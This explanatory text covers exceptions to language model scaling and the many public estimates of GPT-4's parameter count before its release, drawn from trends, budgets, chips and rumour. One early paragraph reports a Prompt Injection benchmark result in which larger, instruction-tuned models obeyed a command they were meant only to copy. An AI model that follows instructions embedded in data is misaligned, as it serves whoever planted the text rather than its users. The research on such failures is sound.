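Modus Tollens also shows how the choice of test can make a decline look like a collapse. The right answer to every question was "Yes", so a slight shift in a model's preference from "Yes" to "No" could take it from getting nearly everything right to getting nearly everything wrong. Many series did fall from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, but that drop is a poor measure of how much the models' probabilities had changed.

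On Prompt Injection, loss on the correct answer in several model series fell until about 10²¹ FLOP of training and then rose. The smallest models couldn't copy the text at all. Models trained with more compute were better at following instructions, so they began to obey the command they were supposed to copy. Models with extra training to follow instructions did worst. The researchers thought this kind of failure was especially likely to continue in larger models unless developers trained them to tell instructions apart from other text.

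Giving PaLM an example helped, even on Prompt Injection. When Wei's team added a single worked question, performance on the four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse with size either recovered in the largest model or stayed level. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, performance rose with size on four tasks, including NeQA and Into the Unknown, and was nearly perfect at every size on Modus Tollens. On Redefine, though, the trend improved partly because the smaller models did worse than they had without the example. These results suggest that many of the failures came from misunderstanding the question, which larger models could correct when given an example.

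### Individual questions

Larger models may get some questions wrong that smaller models get right, even if they score higher on the test overall. This is hard to measure because chance affects individual answers. Suppose a small and a large model would each get a certain question right in 80% of training runs. If we trained one of each, the small one would be right and the large one wrong 16% of the time, although neither size is better at the question.

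In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong and colleagues trained ten models of each size from different random starting points, then briefly trained each one on the test's task in five separate runs. This let them estimate how often each size would answer a particular question correctly under the same training recipe. The larger models were worse on some questions, even after allowing for chance. But if a medium-sized model improved on a small one at a particular question, a large model tended to improve further, so changes on individual questions weren't simply random.

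These experiments isolate the effect of size better than comparing released models does. But the models received extra training for each task, so the share of questions that got worse may differ for models that work only from instructions.

### Exceptions in newer models

Some of the known exceptions disappeared in GPT-4, but at least one did not. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 reached 100%. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI had changed more than size between these models, and McKenzie and colleagues had no details of the GPT-4 versions that produced the five results they received, so the comparison can't show whether extra parameters, more text or other training removed the failures. Lin and colleagues also report that models released soon after TruthfulQA did better on it, though still far below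 the human score.

A model can give both more right answers and more wrong ones than its predecessor if it declines fewer questions. For example, out of 100 questions, one model might answer 40 correctly, get 10 wrong and decline 50, while its successor answers 60 correctly, gets 35 wrong and declines 5. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of change in several families of models. Early models often avoided a question, but larger models with more training to follow instructions more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

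They also found that questions people consider easy were easier for the models too, but that the newer models still made mistakes on them, so a user couldn't rely on a model even for simple questions. The developers had changed size, training text and human feedback together, so these results can't be attributed to size alone.

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. The PaLM results suggest that this should remove some of the older failures, but it can also cause new ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls when a model does more computation before answering. The model's size stays the same, so this is a separate exception to the idea that more computation always helps.

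Ordinary tests also contain exceptions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 115 of 1,485 problems (about 8%) from five benchmarks. The share was 11.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 3.9% on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. The gap between small and large models on the 115 problems was very large by the usual statistical standards, partly because the study selected problems on which larger models did worse. Unlike Zhong's experiments, the study didn't isolate the effect of size by training models many times with the same recipe, so some of the 115 may reflect differences in training or chance.

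## Estimates of GPT-4's size from trends, budgets and hardware

Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people outside OpenAI could estimate its size from public information. They knew how fast earlier models had grown, roughly what a training run cost, how many chips OpenAI had, and the scaling laws for dividing computation between parameters and training text. Their estimates could range from under 200 billion to 20 trillion parameters, depending on which of these they used.

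### Extending the trend

Parameter counts grew by factors of 13 and 117 in the two earlier steps of the series. Another step in that range would have given GPT-4 between 2.2 and 20 trillion parameters. The geometric mean of the two factors gives 6.8 trillion, but two factors that differ ninefold are a weak basis for a forecast.

Extrapolating by time works even worse. Lohn (*Scaling AI*, 2023) puts the gaps between the four GPT releases at about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. Parameter counts grew 1,500-fold over the first two gaps. Growth at the same daily rate over the third would have given GPT-4 about 3 quadrillion parameters, far more than any computer of the time could have trained.

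GPT-3's jump in size also looks smaller when the comparison includes other companies' models, because GPT-3 was only ten times larger than the largest earlier language model. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found only about four jumps of that size among the language models in its data, two of them since 2010. Another tenfold jump would have given GPT-4 1.75 trillion parameters if measured from GPT-3, or 5.4 trillion from Google's PaLM.

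The Epoch AI team collected the sizes of 238 notable machine learning models dating back to the 1950s. Model size grew by about a quarter each year until 2018 and then roughly eightfold each year until 2022. Starting from GPT-3, eightfold annual growth until March 2023 gives nearly 60 trillion parameters. But the team fitted the trend line to models of every kind and size, and GPT-3 was already far above it.

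The researchers thought that models after 2018 were better described as two groups. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters grew about threefold a year. The 27 models with more than 70 billion showed no growth, and few models fell between the groups. The researchers suggested that GPT-3 had created this gap, because anyone who wanted to beat it had to build a model of similar size or find a better method. They also noted that a single server could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters, while larger models required difficult engineering to spread the work over several servers.

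On this reading, GPT-4 would have been about as large as the other big models of 2020 to 2022, most of which had between 100 and 600 billion parameters. The researchers warned that by splitting a small sample this way, they might be reading too much into it. Still, the largest models had not been growing, which was a good reason to doubt another 117-fold increase.

### Jones's argument from corporate budgets

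Two months after GPT-3 appeared, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020) that companies could afford far larger projects than anyone had attempted. He used "overhang" to mean a period when people can already build a much more powerful system but haven't done so because nobody has realised it is possible.

He estimated that GPT-3's training computation cost about $5 million and its staff perhaps another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Given those budgets, a $1 billion language model seemed plausible. Waymo, Google's self-driving-car sister company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product that would take much longer to reach the market.

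GPT-3's training compute was estimated to cost $5 million, so $1 billion would buy 200 times as much at the same price per operation. Jones associated $1 billion with 100 times GPT-3's scale in one place and 1,000 times in another. The higher figure requires cheaper computation, which he thought possible. The $5 million estimate assumed $10,000 chips running at 30 trillion operations a second, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A $1,000 gaming chip could in theory do 125 trillion operations a second, which would cut the cost to about $25 per petaflop/s-day, but he doubted that anyone could train a large model that efficiently in practice.

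Jones's factor of 100 refers to compute. He assumed that training text would grow with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute would go with ten times the text and allow ten times the parameters, or 1.75 trillion. Under the same assumption, 1,000 times the compute gives about 5.5 trillion parameters. Applying the factor of 100 to parameters by mistake would give 17.5 trillion.

He then went through what else might stop such a project.

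| Possible limit | Jones's figures | His view |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws stop holding | Expected at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3 used 3,640 | Perhaps only a result of the short passages used in the experiments |
| Length of passage | GPT-3 handles 2,048 tokens at once, and the cost of longer passages rises with the square of their length | Many possible solutions, but perhaps not within months |
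| Training text | 10 trillion tokens for 1,000 times the compute, while existing books hold more than 10 trillion words | Unlikely to be a limit |
| Connections between chips | 500 chips are hard to connect, and 500,000 are much harder | Possibly serious |
| Supply of chips | GPT-3 needed about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres | Several projects 100 times larger could use up the supply |
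| Competition | Companies can't protect trained models as they can protect drugs | Unimportant while there is so much human work to replace |
| Cost of use | GPT-3 writes about 500 pages for a dollar, and a model 1,000 times larger would charge $2 a page | Still very cheap |

Readers disagreed most about the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to conflict at a certain amount of compute, and GPT-3 had already used more than a third of that amount. One reader concluded that text rather than compute would limit the next model. Another replied that the point of conflict was very uncertain and that GPT-3 had shown no sign that improvement was slowing. Hoffmann's results two years later supported the first reader's emphasis on text.

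One reader also objected that the $5 million covered a single training run, while researchers usually train a model many times to find good settings. Another replied that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once, since it had found a problem with the data but decided against retraining because of the cost. Training only once was less risky because scaling laws let OpenAI predict the result from smaller models.

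Gwern Branwen thought Google and its laboratory DeepMind lacked conviction rather than money. In his view, DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, using the brain as a guide, and Google's AI researchers wanted results they could soon use in products. Only OpenAI had bet on scaling up simple designs.

Nine months later, Jones called his essay "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance of a project ten times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months but thought one 100 times larger very unlikely. He wrote that companies could still afford such projects, but that persuading the people who controlled the money was much harder than he had expected. His argument therefore gives a rough upper limit on what a rich company could have spent, but is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would spend.

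### OpenAI's money and chips

OpenAI had much less money than Google. In a Reddit discussion under a comment by the anonymous user jadecitrusmint, another user multiplied GPT-3's estimated cost of $4 million by 100 and got $400 million, out of the $1 billion OpenAI had received from investors. That user guessed that OpenAI would either raise more money soon or find cheaper methods. A third user expected better chips to provide a speed-up of 10 to 20 times by 2024. These were all guesses, but multiplying the cost by 100 is correct for a model with 100 times the parameters and the same amount of text.

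OpenAI's chips give a more direct limit. In May 2020 Microsoft described a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI, a single system with 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the work in training. Brown and colleagues had trained GPT-3 on an Nvidia chip called the V100, which could manage about 60 trillion operations a second on this kind of work. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days would perform

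10,000 × 60 trillion × 7.8 million seconds = 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about 15 times GPT-3's compute. With the V100's successor, the A100, at about 160 trillion operations a second, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 40 times GPT-3's compute. Reaching 100 times would take ten thousand A100s about seven and a half months.

Microsoft could also have added more chips before GPT-4's training began. It designed and installed its 2020 cluster in only six months, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*. Based on that cluster, 10 to 100 times GPT-3's compute is a reasonable range for GPT-4, though more is possible.

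Memory also limits model size, because training stores several numbers for every parameter. According to Villalobos and colleagues, a single V100 or A100 could hold about one to two billion parameters during training, so 10,000 of them could hold at most 10 to 20 trillion. Actual projects fit fewer parameters on each GPU. Engineers had shown that 3,072 GPUs could train a model with a trillion parameters, and the same ratio gives about 3 trillion for 10,000 GPUs. Villalobos and colleagues expected that dense models beyond 10 trillion parameters would need slower memory outside the GPUs, larger supercomputers or several supercomputers linked together.

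A dense 20-trillion-parameter model would therefore have been extremely difficult to train on the hardware of the time. A 2-trillion-parameter model would have fitted into memory, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether so many parameters were a good use of its compute.

### How the allocation rule changes the estimate

Suppose OpenAI had 10 or 100 times GPT-3's compute. If it gave all the extra compute to parameters, the model would grow by the same factor. Under Kaplan's rule, size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute gives

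175 billion × 10^0.73 = 940 billion parameters.

The newer rule of 20 tokens per parameter makes D equal to 20N. Training compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², and the size is

N = √(C/120).

For ten times GPT-3's compute, the result is √(3.15 × 10²⁴ / 120), or about 160 billion parameters. The table gives the results for both budgets.

| How the developer divides the compute | 10 times GPT-3's compute | 100 times GPT-3's compute |
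|---|---|---|
| All the extra compute goes to parameters | 1.75 trillion parameters, 0.3 trillion tokens | 17.5 trillion parameters, 0.3 trillion tokens |
| Kaplan's rule, starting from GPT-3 | 0.94 trillion parameters, 0.56 trillion tokens | 5.0 trillion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 0.16 trillion parameters, 3.2 trillion tokens | 0.51 trillion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |

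Switching from Kaplan's rule to 20 tokens per parameter makes the estimate about 6 times smaller for the lower compute budget and 10 times smaller for the higher one. Raising the budget tenfold makes the estimate 5.4 times larger under Kaplan's rule and 3.2 times larger under the 20-token rule. The choice of rule therefore mattered more than a tenfold difference in compute. Kaplan's rule with the lower budget predicts a larger model than the 20-token rule with the higher budget.

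A forecast made in 2021 could thus reasonably put GPT-4 in the trillions of parameters, while the same assumptions about money and chips gave a few hundred billion a year later. At 20 training tokens per parameter, OpenAI would have needed about 1,900 times GPT-3's compute to justify 2.2 trillion parameters, and about 160,000 times GPT-3's compute to justify 20 trillion.

### What a trillion parameters would have cost

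The cost of training a trillion-parameter model depends just as heavily on the amount of text. Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated it at about $25 million under the trend before Chinchilla and about $650 million under the Chinchilla trend. The more expensive model would also be much more capable. He based the $650 million figure on 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight A100s for $32.77 an hour and 163 trillion operations a second from each chip. Those assumptions give about $890 million rather than $650 million, or about $310 million at the discounted three-year contract price.

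The lower figure agrees well with an estimate made before GPT-4's release. Patel (2023) calculated in *The AI Brick Wall*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that training a dense trillion-parameter model according to the Chinchilla rule would cost about $300 million. He used a price of $1.50 an hour for each A100, based on a survey of companies that rented them. Training would take 100,000 A100s about three months, and buying the machines would cost a few billion dollars. He thought the largest technology companies could manage this.

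A model with 10 trillion parameters would also need ten times as much text as one with 1 trillion, so training it would cost a hundred times as much, about $30 billion. Training would take more than two years even on a million A100s. Patel therefore put the practical limit for such models between 1 and 10 trillion parameters on the hardware then available.

This limit applies only to models trained on the amount of text the Chinchilla rule requires. At Patel's prices, a developer could have trained 10 trillion parameters on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens for about $40 million, if the engineering had worked. A developer could therefore have afforded an enormous GPT-4, but by 2022 researchers had good evidence that building one would be a poor use of the money.

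The supply of text also suggested smaller sizes. Jones had thought 10 trillion tokens would be easy to find, but he was counting everything people had written, including all books. By early 2023, Epoch AI had estimated that the world held about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and a post by the blogger nostalgebraist had counted only about 3.2 trillion available for training. At 20 tokens per parameter, without repetition, these amounts are enough for models of 500 billion and 160 billion parameters. The two token amounts almost exactly match what the two budgets in the table require.

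After GPT-4's release, Lohn applied the Chinchilla trend to the $100 million that OpenAI claimed to have spent on it. At prices between the three-year and standard rates, this would buy 1.4 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 45 to 130 times GPT-3's compute. Lohn estimated a size of 369 to 520 billion parameters in his main text and 327 to 550 billion in his appendix. He thought OpenAI had probably used several smaller models instead, because they would be cheaper to run.

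He also found little reason to expect much larger budgets soon. From OpenAI's published results on a set of programming problems, he calculated that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of them and a $100 million model 74%. A trillion-dollar model would solve about 91%, less than other researchers had already achieved by using GPT-4 more inventively.

### The cost of running a larger model

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays to run it for every word it writes. The essay *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* argues that this could slow the adoption of very large models. At OpenAI's prices, 750 words from GPT-3 cost 6 cents. If price rose in proportion to parameter count, the same text from a model 1,000 times larger would cost $60, about as much as a good human writer would charge. At that rate, 750 words would have cost about 77 cents from a GPT-4 with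 2.2 trillion parameters and about $7 from one with 20 trillion.

Jones's estimate of $2 a page for a model 1,000 times larger also assumes that parameters grow in proportion to compute. Under his own assumption about text, 1,000 times the compute would increase parameters only about 32-fold. Because the cost of use depends on parameters, it would then be about 6 cents a page.

OpenAI's price was also a poor guide to its costs. One reader replied to the essay that a dollar an hour was enough to rent hardware capable of 100 trillion operations a second. GPT-3 needs roughly 470 billion operations per word, so that hardware could in theory generate about 770,000 words an hour, and OpenAI would have charged about $60 for them. No operator gets full speed from its chips, and chips cost more for a service that must always be available. But if hardware was only a small part of the price, OpenAI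 could have served a considerably larger model without charging more.

Gwern Branwen also objected that a developer can train a large model and then use it to make a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The essay's author replied that this can lose much of the benefit, as it did in the Switch experiments. They also disagreed about mixture-of-experts models. Branwen thought their main purpose was to be cheaper to run, while the author thought they mostly made training faster.

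Lohn calculated how much models would cost to run if developers followed the Chinchilla trend, in which model size grows with about the square root of training cost. A developer who spends 100 times as much on training would get a model that costs ten times as much to run. To get a dollar figure, he calculated how long an A100 would take to read all the parameters from memory for each token and multiplied that time by the rental price. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the result was about $0.24 per thousand tokens, twice the $0.12 that OpenAI charged for GPT-4.

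That would suggest that GPT-4 used fewer parameters for each token than a dense model of over 500 billion. But a service handling many users simultaneously can read each parameter once for all of them, so the real cost could be much lower. Lohn estimated that a smaller model with fewer bits per parameter would cost about $0.04 per thousand tokens. The cost of use was a reason to expect a smaller GPT-4 but didn't set a firm maximum.

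### McAleese's forecast

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese combined most of these considerations in one calculation. He estimated GPT-4's training compute from OpenAI's likely hardware, then used the Chinchilla results to estimate the number of parameters and training tokens from that compute.

He started with GPT-3. At 60 trillion operations a second, a single V100 would have needed about 165 years to train it, so training it in 30 days would have taken roughly 2,000 V100s. For GPT-4, he assumed that OpenAI would use A100s. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and training usually achieves about half of that. He used 160 trillion, a speed that Microsoft and Nvidia had reported when training Megatron-Turing NLG.

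He didn't know how many chips OpenAI would use or for how long, so he gave ranges of 2,000 to 15,000 GPUs and one to six months. He entered these into Squiggle, a program for calculating with uncertain quantities. It treats each range as likely to contain the true value and combines values from across both. The middle of the result is easy to check by hand with the geometric mean of each range, which is about 5,500 GPUs and 2.4 months:

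5,500 × 160 trillion × 6.3 million seconds = 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

His median was 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute. Half of the simulated results fell between 3.2 and 9.7 × 10²⁴.

To estimate the size, he averaged the tables of best model sizes from Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods. In his averages, the best size was 175 billion parameters for 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 280 billion for 1.9 × 10²⁵. His median budget fell between these two budgets, so he concluded that GPT-4 would have between 175 and 280 billion parameters. His best guess was about 200 billion, though he thought the numbers varied too much for a precise estimate. This agreed with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3.

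The averaged table is inconsistent because it pairs 175 billion parameters with 6.67 trillion tokens, which would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the amount listed. With the higher amount, his median budget gives a size slightly below 175 billion parameters. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 217 billion for the same budget, so his estimate was still reasonable.

For the rest of the forecast, he assumed 175 billion parameters and about 4 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as GPT-3. That takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter less than his median. With the published Chinchilla constants, the predicted loss is

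1.69 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 1.87,

compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. He drew a straight line through the losses and MMLU scores of earlier models and predicted that GPT-4 would score 78.9%. He expected a smaller improvement in loss than between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had differed by a factor of about 200 in compute, but thought that new abilities could still make GPT-4 just as impressive.

The hardware assumptions were the weakest part of his estimate. Readers pointed out that OpenAI's cluster had grown well beyond its original 10,000 GPUs, so more than 15,000 might have been available. One cited a report that OpenAI was already training a later model on 25,000. If OpenAI had used 25,000 A100s for six months, the compute budget would have been 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times his median.

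Uncertainty about the number of GPUs and the training time affected the estimate of size less than the estimate of compute. Under the newer rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the lowest values in McAleese's two ranges, 2,000 GPUs for one month, give about 80 billion parameters, and the highest, 15,000 GPUs for six months, give 560 billion. Using 25,000 GPUs for six months would give 720 billion. A tenfold error in the compute budget would therefore change the size estimate by only about a factor of three.

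All these figures assume a dense model. For a mixture-of-experts model, they would estimate only the active parameters. OpenAI had reason to consider such a design if it wanted more parameters than it could practically use for every token. In January 2023, Patel predicted that GPT-4 would use newer techniques to get past the limits of dense models.

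## Estimates of GPT-4's size from insiders, rumour and crowd forecasts

Forecasters who worked from money and chips had to guess how OpenAI would use them, but people at the company knew its plans, and its suppliers might have heard about them. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras Systems, said GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said that the model probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

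### The source of the 100-trillion figure

The figure first appeared in Will Knight's Wired article about Cerebras, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which most manufacturers cut into many chips. It had just announced a way of linking these chips to run a network with 120 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest models of the time. Citing the company's conversations with OpenAI engineers, Feldman told Knight that "GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters" and that it wouldn't be ready for several years.

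Feldman didn't say whether the engineers had described a plan or a distant ambition. The article also quotes Altman, though not on GPT-4's size. He thought much more progress was possible on current hardware but said it would be great if Cerebras's hardware were even more capable. He said it was hard to be sure whether a version of GPT 100 times larger would be smarter, but that he was "optimistic". That model would have had 17.5 trillion parameters, less than a fifth of Feldman's figure.

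Feldman also had a commercial interest in the subject, because customers would have a reason to buy hardware that could hold a 100-trillion-parameter model if they believed OpenAI was about to build one. Mike Demler, an industry analyst, told Knight that the new technology only made sense for training the very largest models and that its market was uncertain. Cerebras had not trained a model of the advertised size and had filled its test network with made-up parameters.

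In an interview with VentureBeat the same week, Feldman said Google had increased its parameter counts about 1,000-fold in two years. At that rate, a successor to GPT-3 would have reached 100 trillion parameters in less than two years. But the latest Google model he had in mind had 1.6 trillion parameters in total, which matches Switch-C, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how fast dense models like GPT-3 were growing.

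Feldman also called the new system "brain-scale" and said that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. He gave the same number for GPT-4. This may be a coincidence, or his conversation with OpenAI may have been about eventually matching the brain, which would also explain why he expected the model to take several years. OpenAI released GPT-4 only 19 months later.

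### What 100 trillion parameters would have required

At two bytes each, 100 trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes, more than 300 times the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training needs much more memory than storage. Cerebras offered 2.4 petabytes for 120 trillion parameters, or 20 bytes per parameter, and at that ratio a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 would have needed 2 petabytes. Villalobos and colleagues put the limit for training at one to two billion parameters per GPU. At that limit, OpenAI, whose 2020 cluster had 10,000 GPUs, would have needed between 50,000 and 100,000 just to hold the model.

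The computation depends on how much text OpenAI would have used. The table assumes a dense model, 10,000 A100 chips each running at 160 trillion operations a second, and a price of $1.50 per chip-hour.

| | GPT-3's 300 billion tokens | Kaplan's rule, starting from GPT-3 | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
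| Multiple of GPT-3's compute | 570 | 6,000 | 3.8 million |
| Training time | 3.6 years | 37 years | 24,000 years |
| Cost | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $3 trillion |

The last column is impossible. It would require about 200 times as much high-quality text as Epoch AI estimated exists. Cerebras claimed that its hardware would do the calculations in a fiftieth of the usual time, but that would still be nearly 500 years instead of 24,000.

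A large company could have paid for the training in the first column, but it would have gained very little. With that much text, even unlimited parameters would lower the loss only from 2.00 to 1.94, based on the published Chinchilla constants. The model would also have been expensive to use. If OpenAI's price had risen in proportion to parameters, 750 words would have cost about $34 instead of 6 cents.

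Readers of Wired couldn't have calculated that small gain in August 2021, before the Chinchilla results. But they could have multiplied parameters by tokens and seen that the model would need hundreds of times GPT-3's compute, even if it was trained on no more text than GPT-3.

### From one remark to millions of readers

In *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, the blogger Alberto Romero traced how the claim spread and took part of the blame. In September 2021 he had published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters", which about 100,000 people read. He later noticed that he had unintentionally made the claim firmer. His headline left out Feldman's "about" before 100 trillion, and he also wrote "a few years" where Feldman had said "several years".

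Romero corrected the number in April 2022, in an article that drew about 200,000 views, and put a warning on the original. By then other writers had also repeated Feldman's claim. People on social media began posting charts with a small dot for GPT-3 beside an enormous circle for GPT-4, usually without a source. The charts spread much further after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two of them reached 5 million views on Twitter.

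One such post, from 11 January 2023, said GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy" and stated the two parameter counts as fact. Romero remembered only Wired as a source before his own article, so the later posts added no independent evidence, though a reader who had seen the number in ten places might have thought it well supported.

On OpenAI's user forum, one person asked whether the chart was real. Another replied that 100 trillion parameters would be shocking but 1 trillion was reasonable. They said the larger model would cost between $1 and $10 per answer to run and would probably have too little training text.

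Altman dismissed the claim in a January 2023 interview with the journalist Connie Loizos. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, he called the numbers "complete bullshit". Futurism reported the same words and linked them to a viral post about 100 trillion parameters. The phrase doesn't appear in a lightly edited *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. There, Loizos mentions a chart she saw on Twitter, and Altman calls the rumour mill "a ridiculous thing" and says people are "begging to be disappointed" because they expect a machine with general, human-like intelligence. A few days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the chart.

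Altman's denial is much better evidence than Feldman's remark. He made it two months before the release, when he must have known roughly how large GPT-4 was. He had a motive to play down its size, since inflated hopes would make any real product look weak, but he was also an investor in Cerebras, which stood to gain if people expected gigantic models. His denial ruled out 100 trillion parameters but left open whether GPT-4 had 200 billion or several trillion.

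Fortune (2023) wrote the day after GPT-4's release that people had known about the project for at least a year and had speculated wildly about it. The speculation continued after the release. In April 2023 Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of ever larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Some took this as a hint that GPT-4 was small, but it could equally mean that GPT-4 was already so large that OpenAI didn't want to go much further.

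### Altman's remarks in September 2021

Altman had rejected the 100-trillion figure within weeks of the Wired article. In *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup*, JoshuaFox (2021) invited readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten to question Altman on 5 September. About 250 people attended, many from LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss AI and its risks. One attendee posted notes on the forum.

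The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* is based on those notes. It reports that Altman said GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more computing power. He said progress would come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning (further training for particular uses). He also said that the model would handle only text and would take longer passages than GPT-3's 2,048 tokens. According to Altman, a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off, and OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. He expected people to be surprised by how much better AI could become without more parameters.

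No recording of the event exists. The forum's moderators removed the notes while they asked Altman what he wanted, and the note-taker did not repost them after he said he preferred to talk to the community more or less off the record. Attendees disagreed about whether anyone had made this clear at the time.

They also disagreed about the accuracy of the notes. One attendee wrote that the notes misrepresented Altman and that some points were wrong, giving the example of whether a later model, GPT-5, could pass for human in conversation. Altman had apparently said that OpenAI could probably manage this with a lot of effort but didn't plan to try. In the notes, this was shortened to say that GPT-5 might be able to do it but that it probably wasn't worth the effort. The note-taker replied that the two versions meant the same thing and denied having claimed that the notes were exact.

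The remarks about GPT-4's size have somewhat better support than that dispute might suggest. Another attendee, adding to the notes, recalled that when someone asked how many parameters GPT-4 would have, Altman said the big changes were in the model's structure, not its parameter count. Yet another attendee remembered him comparing parameters to gigahertz, a measure of processor speed that people once used to compare computers but later stopped caring about. Altman expected people to compare models by training compute instead.

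Several people who were there agreed on the direction of what Altman said, but none could supply his exact words. "Not much larger" might mean 200 billion parameters or 500 billion. It's also unclear whether he meant total or active parameters, which would matter a great deal if the new structure was a mixture of experts. He was also describing a model that OpenAI would not release for another 18 months, and the company could have changed its plans before then.

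### Longer training or a larger model

LessWrong readers tried to work out why OpenAI would spend far more computation on a model of about the same size. The decision was strange under Kaplan's rule, which most of them probably had in mind.

One participant inferred that larger models had stopped producing noticeably better text. They reasoned that OpenAI could easily afford a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so if it chose not to build one, it probably didn't expect much benefit. Another replied that Altman had also spoken of using much more compute. This was consistent with scaling still working, because OpenAI might have found a better use for the compute than extra parameters.

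A third participant thought that OpenAI would train a model like GPT-3 for much longer. GPT-3 had not completed one full pass through its training collection, and larger models were becoming difficult to offer to customers. The participant also had some experience with enormous models that did worse than expected because they were undertrained.

A fourth participant objected that, under the scaling laws, a model should not be trained until it stops improving. This participant asked why OpenAI would start doing so now, and whether Altman had actually said that it would train a similar model for longer. The third participant could no longer remember whether Altman had said this or whether they had inferred it, and edited the comment to say so. An estimate that began as a deduction could easily have circulated as a statement by OpenAI's chief executive.

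Later formulas allow a comparison of the two proposals. With ten times GPT-3's compute, a model of the same size could train on 3 trillion tokens, or about 17 per parameter. Kaplan's rule would instead give a model with 940 billion parameters, trained on 560 billion tokens.

| | Predicted loss, published Chinchilla constants | Predicted loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's size, 3 trillion tokens | 1.88 | 1.93 |
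| 940 billion parameters, 560 billion tokens | 1.94 | 1.96 |

Longer training is better under both sets of constants. The participant who proposed it was right that it was a good use of compute, and the objection rested on a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues would overturn in 2022. If the notes were accurate, the combination Altman described, a similar size with much more compute, was close to the later Chinchilla recommendation. OpenAI might have made a similar discovery privately, but it could also have made the same choice because a larger model would cost more to run.

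To use ten times as much compute as GPT-3 on a model of the same size, OpenAI would have needed far more text than GPT-3's training collection held, or about six passes through that collection. It held about 500 billion tokens, and one full pass would have taken only two thirds more compute than GPT-3 used.

The fourth participant suggested that part of the extra computation might have gone into using the model instead of training it, because Altman had talked about future models that could think for longer about harder questions. The Decoder's wording, that GPT-4 would "require significantly more computing power", fits either reading. Anyone who converted Altman's remark into a number of training tokens was therefore assuming that he meant computation for training, which he may not have.

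### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines people's probabilities for future events into a community forecast. It ran two questions about GPT-4's parameters and one about its training compute. The stored values should be interpreted carefully, because people could change their forecasts on at least two of the questions long after GPT-4's release in March 2023. By then they could use unofficial reports about the model, which are much better evidence than anything the public had in 2022.

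| Question | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast | When the stored value dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, first question | 110 | 3.6 trillion | 1.4 to 8.9 trillion | Stored in 2025, with no date for the last forecast |
| Parameters, second question | 70 | 1.77 trillion | 1.68 to 1.85 trillion | End of 2024, long after the release |
| Training compute | 43 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given | Final value, and the question was still open after the release |

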